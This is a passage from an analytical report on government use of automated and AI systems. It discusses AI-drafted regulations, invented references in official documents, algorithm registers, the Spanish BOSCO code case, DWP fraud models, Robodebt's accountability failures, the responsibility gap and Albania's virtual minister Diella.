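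The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, because Deloitte had also examined the system itself and could have reached sound conclusions but supported them badly. But if a tenth of the references could be removed without changing the advice, the advice probably never depended on them. Rudge argued that readers could not trust recommendations that rested on an undisclosed method. His objection is strongest for the legal analysis, where the quoted judgment was supposed to be the evidence.

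### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, a language model, and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for staff, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. Officials hoped to get a first draft in 20 minutes and to have a rule ready for White House review within 30 days. According to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said that it wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect or even very good.

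Supporters of using AI to draft federal rules have a reasonable case. These rules often take years, and a delayed safety rule can lead to deaths just as a bad one can. Much of the text is routine, such as summaries of earlier rules and standard legal statements, and a language model can draft it quickly, leaving experts more time for difficult questions. Officials still review the draft, the public can comment on it, and courts can strike down the final rule. Language models have also improved a great deal since the first reports of invented references.

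Staff who spoke to ProPublica objected that a mistake in the department's rules could lead to injuries or deaths, because these rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. They said writing a rule takes detailed knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court decisions. The department had also lost many experienced employees, including lawyers, so fewer people were left to catch errors. One person who attended the demonstration said Gemini's document lacked the text that would go into the federal code.

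The missing text is the easiest problem to fix, since any lawyer would notice it. Problems in the explanation that accompanies a rule are more serious. In the Hennepin County case, the government's lawyer told Cooper that the new conditions were milder than they looked. Cooper refused to consider this, because a court may judge an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted. If a model writes a plausible reason that no official had, the agency may have to defend that reason in court and cannot later replace it with a better one.

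Drafting also helps officials find out whether a rule makes sense. Someone who has to explain why a pipeline needs inspection every five years may realise that the evidence supports every three. If a model writes the explanation, they have less reason to check. A model could help by arguing against the proposal or listing studies that contradict it, but that would add work to a process the department wants to shorten. The plan is more convincing for routine rules than for those that depend on a contested reading of safety evidence.

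### Whether checking by officials is enough

Governments usually answer these concerns by pointing to human review. In *Consult*, the official record for the tool of the same name, DSIT describes the output as a guide that civil servants must quality-assure before using it in a report. The Department for Transport also requires officials to review CAT's themes.

The Scottish trial gives this answer some support. Officials changed the themes of 40% of answers, so they were not simply approving what they saw. They also spent longer on long answers than on short ones. But checking every answer takes time, and the same officials said they would prefer not to. For the water review, experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in that time, while the consultation had more than 50,000 responses and dozens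 of questions.

The invented references are stronger evidence against relying on officials alone. Each document came from a public body or passed through one before publication, and looking up the references would have taken a few hours at most. In each case, an outsider pointed out the problem. These cases show that a document can have someone responsible for it without anyone having checked its sources. They don't show how often officials catch such mistakes, because they include only the failures that became public.

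The word "checking" covers several tasks, which is part of the problem. Software can search library databases to test whether a reference exists, and agencies have little excuse for skipping this step. Somebody then has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim, which takes longer but is ordinary research work. Neither check can reveal a contrary study that the model left out. To find such studies, an agency could ask a second official to search for opposing evidence before seeing the draft. Similarly, to find out which comments a sorting tool has lost, officials need to read some answers without the tool's labels.

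A random sample will still miss most comments that only two or three people made. It is better to read in full the submissions from people with specialist knowledge, as the water review did, and to read every answer that fits no theme. Reviewers in the disability benefits trial took a median of 19 seconds per answer, so the roughly 3,200 answers that fitted no theme would take about 17 hours to read at that pace. However, these answers are hard to pick out without reading everything, because Consult hardly ever used the "Other" label in Scotland and had no such option in the disability benefits trial.

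## Transparency: registers, source code and explanations

Outsiders caught the invented references in official documents because the documents were public. Software that decides individual cases is harder to check because an agency can run it for years without telling the people it affects.

Transparency can mean that the public knows a system exists, that outsiders can inspect how it works, or that people learn why it reached a decision about them. A government can offer any one of these without the others. The Dutch government, for instance, announced its SyRI projects but kept the risk model secret. An agency can also explain a decision without disclosing any code, for example by telling a claimant in a letter that their income was €40 over the limit.

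### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave three reasons why people cannot see how software reaches a result. The owner may keep it secret, to protect a product or to stop people from evading it. Most people also cannot read code, so they would not understand a program even if it were published. And a machine-learning model may combine so many features in such complex ways that even its developers cannot follow it.

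Publishing source code solves only the problem of secrecy. Claimants who cannot read code need a plain-language summary, or a journalist or lawyer who can find someone to read it for them. If the model is too complex to understand, the agency can replace it with a simpler one, or experts can run invented cases through it, changing one detail at a time to see how the result changes.

To test how personal characteristics affect a model's scores, experts need the trained model as well as the code that produced it. Until 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* later obtained the model and its code. The code showed how the city had built the model, but they needed the model itself to score imaginary people and see how a person's sex or command of Dutch changed the result.

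### Registers

An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the automated systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in 2020. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared national and international lists containing 8,368 records from 72 countries. They checked which of 23 kinds of information each list had a field for, and how often agencies filled in those fields.

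Every list named the system and the organisation responsible, and most described what the system did. Few had fields that would help someone challenge the system. Das and Guha found a field for appeals only in the US list, and fields for risks only in the US and Dutch lists. Both counts are slightly too low, because British entries have headings for both. Only two lists had a field for the system's legal basis, and only two had one for outside evaluation. The US list had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but on average agencies had completed only 55% of the information.

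In mid-2026 the US list had 3,611 entries, the Dutch register 1,507 and the British one 133. Canada's federal register opened in November 2025 with just over 400 entries. These totals do not reliably show which government uses the most AI. About 45% of the American entries were still in development, while 91% of the Dutch ones were in operation. The Dutch register also includes municipalities, whereas the British one mainly covers central government.

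The lists are also incomplete. A European inventory has 135 British systems, and Das and Guha could match only six of them to the 133 in the government's own register. They probably missed some matches because the same system can have different names, but someone looking for a system in one list may well not find it. In an OECD survey they cite, 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, but only three required agencies to list their uses. Another ten had voluntary lists.

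### BOSCO and the right to inspect code

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, built an online calculator for checking eligibility. Some users reported that BOSCO had rejected them even though they were eligible according to the calculator. BOSCO gave no reasons, so they could not tell which program was wrong.

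Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council refused to release it but granted access to technical documents and test results. These were enough for Civio to show that year that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting eligible people, as it recounts in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio still wanted the code so it could look for other errors.

The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would endanger security. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), a government report warned that outsiders could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency and access tax data. Two lower courts accepted these arguments.

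The Supreme Court overturned their decisions in September 2025. Its judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), treats access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. Civio (2025) summarises the reasoning on the government's two objections:

- **Intellectual property:** the government had not explained how disclosure would harm it. Its claim was also weaker than a company's, because the state owned BOSCO and used it for a public service, with no plans to sell it.
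- **Security:** publication can create risks, but developers can usually foresee them and design the software accordingly. Outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses so that the agency can fix them. If a general warning about security were enough, nobody could ever obtain any government code.

The judges also gave weight to how BOSCO worked. It made the decision itself, and one mistake in the code could deny the discount to thousands of people, whereas an official's mistake usually affects only one. The code contained only rules, so Civio could read it without seeing any applicant's data.

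Courts must still weigh the specific risks in each case, so the ruling does not require governments to publish all their software. A fraud model bought from a company would be a harder case than BOSCO. The law already sets out who qualifies for the electricity discount, so BOSCO's code could reveal little to someone trying to cheat, except where the program departed from the law.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. It also counted 1,266 transparency rulings issued between 2015 and March 2025 that Spanish public bodies had not complied with. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio is preparing to use the judgment to request other algorithms, including some used in social security and public employment services.

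### What an explanation must contain

A rejected household could not have learned much about its own case from the source code. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how automated decisions must be explained to the people they affect. The case concerned a private company, but public bodies in the EU have to follow the same GDPR rules.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment the operator had relied on.

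The EU judges held that a person in CK's position is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could understand them. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

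An agency applying this to an electricity discount might write: "The tax register shows that your household of two had an income of €12,600 last year. The limit is €12,000, so you would have qualified with €600 less. If the figure is wrong, send us your tax return by 30 June." The applicant would then know which record to check, which rule the agency applied and how to challenge the result.

Explanations like this are less straightforward for a risk score. Suppose an agency refuses anyone with more than 50 points, and a claimant has 60: 25 for a new bank account, 20 for a recent move and 15 for an earlier overpayment. Removing any one of these would have brought the score below 50. The agency therefore has three true explanations and should give all of them, though it may be tempted to give only the one that is hardest to dispute. Even if the model is too complex to read, the agency can find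 such explanations by changing the claimant's data and rerunning the model.

An explanation that is easy to understand may still be false. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the firm's account. The EU judges chose an explanation that is easier to read but harder for her to check. Their ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this, because a company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This works if someone takes the case that far, but few would over a €10 phone contract.

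The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an official approve each result. The court limited this option in 2023, when it ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on the score.

### Britain's welfare fraud models

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A machine-learning model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for fraud risk, and an official decides on the requests it flags. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024/25.

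The model's entry in the British register, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), explains what the model is for and says that it finds fraud about three times as effectively as random checks. But 17 of the entry's fields contain only the words "Withheld under FOI Act - S31", a reference to the freedom of information exemption for law enforcement. The department withheld the training data, the model's design and how often it uses the model. It also withheld the model's name, although the name is the title of the entry.

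DSIT's entry for Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, is far more open. It names the language model, links to the code and includes an unflattering test, in which Consult agreed with a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two human labellers. DWP can fairly disclose less about its own tool, which fraudsters have reason to evade. But disclosing the number of requests scored seems unlikely to help anyone cheat.

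Outside pressure led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to disclose more about its AI fraud detection system. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal fairness analysis, which showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. After criticism from parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish such analyses, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* adds that the department had gone to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

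The published analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups by how likely the model was to refer their requests to an official and how likely those referrals were to be correct, meaning that the official refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
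| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination but promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. It called the results for couples and ill people good because both of their ratios were below 1. This is a weak test, because the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants even though referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

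The figures also allow a rough estimate of who bears the mistakes. Let *r* be a group's ratio for referrals, *c* its ratio for correct referrals, and *p* the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. Then

relative likelihood of a wrong referral = *r*(1 − *cp*) / (1 − *p*).

For people aged 55 to 65, the result is at least 2.80 whatever *p* is, and about 4 if *p* is 50%. Couples were more likely than single claimants to face a wrong referral if *p* was above about 21%. The department published the ratios but not *p*, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was that high.

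A wrong referral usually does little harm. Half of the people whom officials cleared waited at most a day longer than those with no fraud check. But the model's benefit also seems small. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, DWP said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. DWP argued that its wider controls had prevented far more fraud indirectly.

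The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not test for bias by race, sex or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that such systems may be "untestable for discrimination".

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of these referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The next month the DWP told Parliament that it was running a live test of a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims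 for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all decisions. The October answer may have been literally true, since a review is not a fraud investigation, but it would not have helped a claimant who wanted to know whether software had selected their claim.

### Whether disclosure helps cheats

Governments defend secrecy mainly by arguing that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. This concern is serious when a model uses facts that claimants supply themselves. If a recent change of address adds points to a claimant's risk score, a fraudster who knows this can give an old address.

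Other features are much harder to fake. Employers report wages to the tax office, so a claimant can't change the figure without an employer's help, and nobody can change their age. If a model gave extra points to people over 55, publishing that fact would help honest claimants complain and would be little use to a fraudster. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, and someone using a false identity can also invent a birth date. But the department can check birth dates against official records, and that check would also stop frauds that the model misses.

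The risk of fraud also depends on which details an agency publishes. A fraudster could use the model's exact cut-off and the points for each answer to plan a claim. Error rates, savings and results for different groups would not help a fraudster, and the public needs them to judge whether the model is fair and worth using.

DWP could also measure whether disclosure encourages fraud. It already sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. If it published more about the model and fraudsters learned to get low scores, officials would find more fraud in that sample. These random checks can also catch fraudsters who get low scores.

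An independent body can inspect in confidence what an agency has good reason to keep secret. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the Advances model after hearing concerns about nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the IMA was satisfied, based on classified information, that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA closed the inquiry, concluding that EU citizens with protected rights face no greater risk of disadvantage. That may be right, but the model still refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so other features must be producing the difference. The IMA did not say which ones, and the public cannot check its conclusion.

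### Trust and challenges

Experiments suggest that explanations build trust better than access to code does. In a 2023 study, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave people two imaginary cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible, although the effects differed between the cases. In 2016, René Kizilcec studied 103 online students who had been marked by an algorithm. Those with lower marks than they expected trusted the system more if they got a short explanation of the procedure, but adding more detail cancelled the benefit. Both studies measured trust, which a good explanation can raise even if the system is bad.

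Evidence on whether disclosure leads people to contest decisions is much thinner, and most of it comes from individual cases. Applicants rejected by BOSCO had reason to object because Civio's calculator gave them a second answer. In Britain, charities and MPs have made most use of the information about DWP's model. Claimants can appeal against a refused advance, but they are unlikely to know that the model flagged them. DWP does not tell even the reviewing official about the flag, so that the score cannot sway the decision. This is a sensible safeguard against bias, but it also means the official cannot explain the model's part in the case. The department could solve this by telling the claimant after the decision.

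An agency could test whether explanations help by sending full explanations to a random half of the people it rejects. It would need to compare both the number of appeals and the number that succeed, because a clear explanation may persuade people with weak cases not to appeal. Total appeals could then fall even as more wrongly rejected people win.

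## Accountability when an automated scheme fails

An explanation helps a wrongly rejected claimant only if somebody will hear the complaint and can act on it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to bad publicity. A body other than the forum may impose these consequences. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot give an agency orders, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's report.

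Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, responsibility and legal liability. Transparency means providing information, but an agency can publish an entry in an algorithm register without anyone questioning it. Responsibility is broader than accountability, because an official can be responsible for a mistake that no forum examines. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a government can meet it by settling a lawsuit without any official having to explain what happened.

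### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed annual income instead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two:

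1. It took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. It spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they did not prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose Lee earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost the job and spent the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The software divides the year's earnings by 26, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and nobody earning A$1,000 a fortnight qualifies for it, the software calculates that Lee owes 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. Sam also earned A$26,000, but earned it while claiming benefits and hid the income.

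| | Fortnightly income off benefits | Fortnightly income on benefits | Average | True debt | Calculated debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Sam | A$0 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |

The annual total is the same for both, so no calculation that uses only that total can tell Lee from Sam.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but very few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed official data for the later royal commission, reported in The Conversation that fewer than 3% of youth payment recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share among recipients with earnings was about 5% for unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and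 then claimed a student benefit. The software spread her wages over both halves.

### Why the debts were unlawful

The department's method moved the burden of proof to the claimant. The law set benefits according to actual fortnightly income, and a debt existed only if someone had received too much. An annual total could not show that. Neither could a claimant's failure to reply, but the department treated it as confirming the debt. Its demands went back to 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips more than five years old.

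According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some of these people had been overpaid, and a few owed at least as much as the government took, but their debts were still unlawful if the only evidence for them was an average.

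Officials had plenty of warnings:

- **Late 2014:** lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law.
- **February 2015:** a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation.
- **Early 2017:** Colleen Taylor, who worked at the Department of Human Services, emailed its head about a "very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income, as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts.
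- **July 2017:** the tax office asked for assurances about how the department was using its data.

The cabinet committee that approved the scheme in March 2015 did not get the first two warnings. The paper it received did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful.

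### The tribunal and the Ombudsman

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal was one of two forums that examined Robodebt while it was running. It could question the department about a debt and cancel it. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why averaging was unlawful. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a speech published by the Department of Social Services, the minister Bill Shorten said the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases. Shorten was a political opponent of the ministers who had run the scheme, but he attributed the figure to the royal commission.

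The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public. Accepting the losses also cost little. The average debt was about A$4,100, so giving up 424 of them would have cost about A$1.7 million, or 0.1% of everything the government claimed. Each tribunal ruling affected only one person's debt. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key ruling.

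The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could look at the whole scheme. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it after a pause that had begun in January. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply. A second reply wrongly suggested that the department had since changed its plans for averaging, which would have made the advice out of date.

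The Ombudsman's report therefore did more harm than no investigation would have, because it gave ministers an independent endorsement to quote. The forum depended on the actor for its information and did not find out that the information was false.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish its important first-level decisions on social security, and that agencies have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government had carried out the recommendations on the Ombudsman by February 2026. These changes should help against evasive agencies, but an official willing to lie may also be willing to break a duty to assist.

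### Courts and inquiries

The courts had more effect because a judgment against the government in a test case would in practice have applied to everyone with an averaged debt. Amato's case led the government to admit in 2019 that her debt was unlawful. A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to pay about A$112 million on top of refunding and cancelling debts. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a bungle was usually more likely than a conspiracy.

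Murphy had not seen all the evidence. The royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, could compel people to testify and hand over documents. The government produced over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that officials had acted dishonestly to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Holmes could not punish anyone, but referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

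On 11 March 2026 that commission found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had told colleagues at Social Services in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging, knowing that it would. The commission cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because their key admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Rules against self-incrimination are justified, but here they meant that the body best able to get an explanation could do little with it.

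Both had already retired. In 2024 a separate disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but it could impose penalties such as fines only on those still employed. The royal commission had recommended allowing formal disciplinary findings against officials who have left.

The inquiries did lead to more money for the victims. Documents released by the royal commission suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. Two members of the class action therefore sought to reopen the first settlement and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires such knowledge or recklessness. The government settled again, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The settlement also covers close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death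 that a Robodebt had contributed to.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims from mid-2028. About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026, far fewer than the 433,000 who had received demands, and those who never registered will get nothing from the new fund. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance. The compensation comes from public funds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

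Forums also need insiders who are willing to give evidence. An employee of Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, alleges that the agency mistreated her for taking part in the royal commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If she is right, other employees will have learned that giving evidence can be risky.

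### Many hands

Bovens uses the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. The two Robodebt inquiries disagreed about how to solve it in the case of Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Morrison had been told in the February briefing that the scheme needed new legislation, but the March cabinet paper said that it did not. Holmes found that Morrison should have asked why, and had allowed cabinet to be misled.

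The anti-corruption commission rejected this criticism. The scheme was one of 51 social services proposals that cabinet's spending committee considered within a few weeks, and the committee's ministers relied on short summaries from the finance department. The commission reasoned that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have reassured him. By then several of them sincerely believed that averaging was lawful, because staff had long used it by hand as a last resort.

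This is a good defence against an accusation of dishonesty, but a less convincing account of a minister's duties. The government's cabinet handbook expected ministers to take "full responsibility for the content, quality and accuracy" of the advice they put forward. If overwork excuses the minister and sincere belief excuses the officials, a bad scheme can go ahead without anyone having to answer for it. Bovens describes a hierarchical alternative, in which the person at the top answers to outsiders for the whole organisation and then deals with subordinates internally. This can be unfair to an overworked minister, but the minister has the most power to slow things down.

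### Whether the software was to blame

Robodebt involved no machine learning, though it often appears in discussions of AI. Its central calculation was a division and a comparison, which anyone could check with a calculator. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", since it kept following its rules until a person changed them.

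Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argued that people had failed, rather than the machine, because they misjudged what it could do. This is mostly right, but Ilyushina's comparison of the software to an underqualified employee makes the problem sound like one of ability. Even the most capable employee could not have worked out Lee's fortnightly income from an annual total and would have had to get the payslips.

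Automation still made the harm much greater. When staff did the work by hand, they used averaging as a last resort, and the time each case took limited how many people they could pursue. The software made averaging the default for hundreds of thousands of people, and fewer staff were there to notice debts that made no sense. Officials decided to remove the manual work, so blaming "the algorithm" is misleading.

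Robodebt was so simple that technical opacity cannot explain why so few people were held accountable for it. The main obstacles were a misleading cabinet paper, unpublished rulings and false statements to an investigator. A government could repeat all of these with a far more advanced system, and its officials could then more plausibly blame the system's complexity.

### The responsibility gap

That excuse has a serious philosophical version. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap":

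1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
2. The behaviour of a learning system depends on patterns it picks up from data, so its developers and users cannot always foresee or control what it does.
3. The system cannot be responsible itself.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody is responsible.

When an automated scheme fails, institutions may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they could barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker who must approve hundreds of risk scores a day could end up in this position.

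Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reply that public bodies create such gaps through their own design decisions. Large organisations have always had to assign responsibility for work that no single person fully understood, and they did so with procedures, records and chains of command. The paper treats AI as a new part of that structure. It proposes three rules:

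- Keep clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
- Make sure people can verify that the system works correctly.
- Use AI only where it weakens neither a public body's faithfulness to the law nor its ability to provide long-term stability.

Schmitz and Bryson agree with Matthias that the machine cannot be responsible. Accountability works on people partly because they want to avoid losing money, status or freedom. A developer can program a system to respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of them. Switching off a faulty system may protect the public, but it does not work as a deterrent. Schmitz and Bryson warn of "ethics sinks", gaps in accountability that stay hidden because people wrongly treat the machine as the responsible party.

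Most of the disagreement is about the second step of Matthias's argument. An agency may be unable to predict which claimants its model will wrongly reject, but it can predict that there will be some and measure how many. It is fair to hold the agency responsible for choosing to use a model with that error rate and for how it treats the people affected. Lawmakers can also assign liability without blame, as many legal systems do when they make owners pay for a dog's first bite. The remaining gap is blame for a single, unpredictable harm from a system that an agency tested carefully, and victims may care less about blame than about an explanation and a remedy.

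Schmitz and Bryson are too confident about verification. They argue that officials in a bureaucracy can always judge a system's results, even if they cannot follow how it works, and give the example of software that finds disputed points in two documents. An official can check those results by reading the documents. A fraud score is harder to check, because the truth may come out only after a long investigation. Whether officials can realistically check individual outputs is a separate problem. Where an agency cannot verify results at all, the paper's own second rule implies that the agency should not use the system.

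Robodebt supports the view that institutions create their own gaps in responsibility, since responsibility became blurred even though the scheme used no learning system. However, it is not a direct test of Matthias's claim, because the officials could foresee the errors and some had legal advice that pointed to the problem.

### Diella

Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's online services portal. In September that year the prime minister, Edi Rama, named it minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would be free of corruption. It appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress and gave a speech to parliament. Opposition politicians objected that a minister must be a human citizen.

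Rama argued that software, unlike the officials who award contracts, cannot take bribes or favour relatives. Procurement corruption is a problem in Albania, and a system that applied the same published criteria to every bid could make favouritism harder. But the people who write the criteria, supply the documents and maintain the software can still be corrupt. The state agency that built Diella came under investigation for rigged tenders and links to a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which cites the investigative network of that name. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation does not prove either accusation, but it undermines the idea that a software minister removes corruptible people from the process.

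Diella also does not meet Bovens's definition. If a construction firm lost a tender and complained, Diella could generate a fluent justification, but this might have nothing to do with how the system had ranked the bids. Members of parliament could put questions to it, but the agency that runs it would control the answers. Parliament could also vote to remove it, but it has no career or reputation to lose. Calling it a minister therefore encourages the mistake that Schmitz and Bryson describe.

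The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the legal accountability gap was smaller than the title of minister suggested. Rama's later statements fit that arrangement better than they fit the title. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Gazeta Shqip's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama* reports that in the same speech he called for better intelligence "in the hands of those who bear responsibility".

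24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports from a forum in Paris that Rama described procurement run entirely with AI as an aim. Diella is not known to have been solely responsible for any contract award, so it is poor evidence about whether learning systems create unavoidable gaps. If Albania achieves that aim, the decree will make Rama answerable for thousands of tenders that no prime minister could examine. A losing bidder would be better served by a named procurement official who has to sign each award, explain it to an appeals body and risk losing the job over it.

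## Human review and impact assessment before use

Courts and inquiries can hold officials to account only after an automated scheme has done harm. To prevent harm, governments mostly rely on impact assessments and human review. In an impact assessment, an agency conducts a structured review of a system's likely harms before using it. In human review, an official with the power to change the result examines the system's output. An assessment covers the whole system, while a reviewer usually sees one case at a time, so each can catch faults that the other misses.

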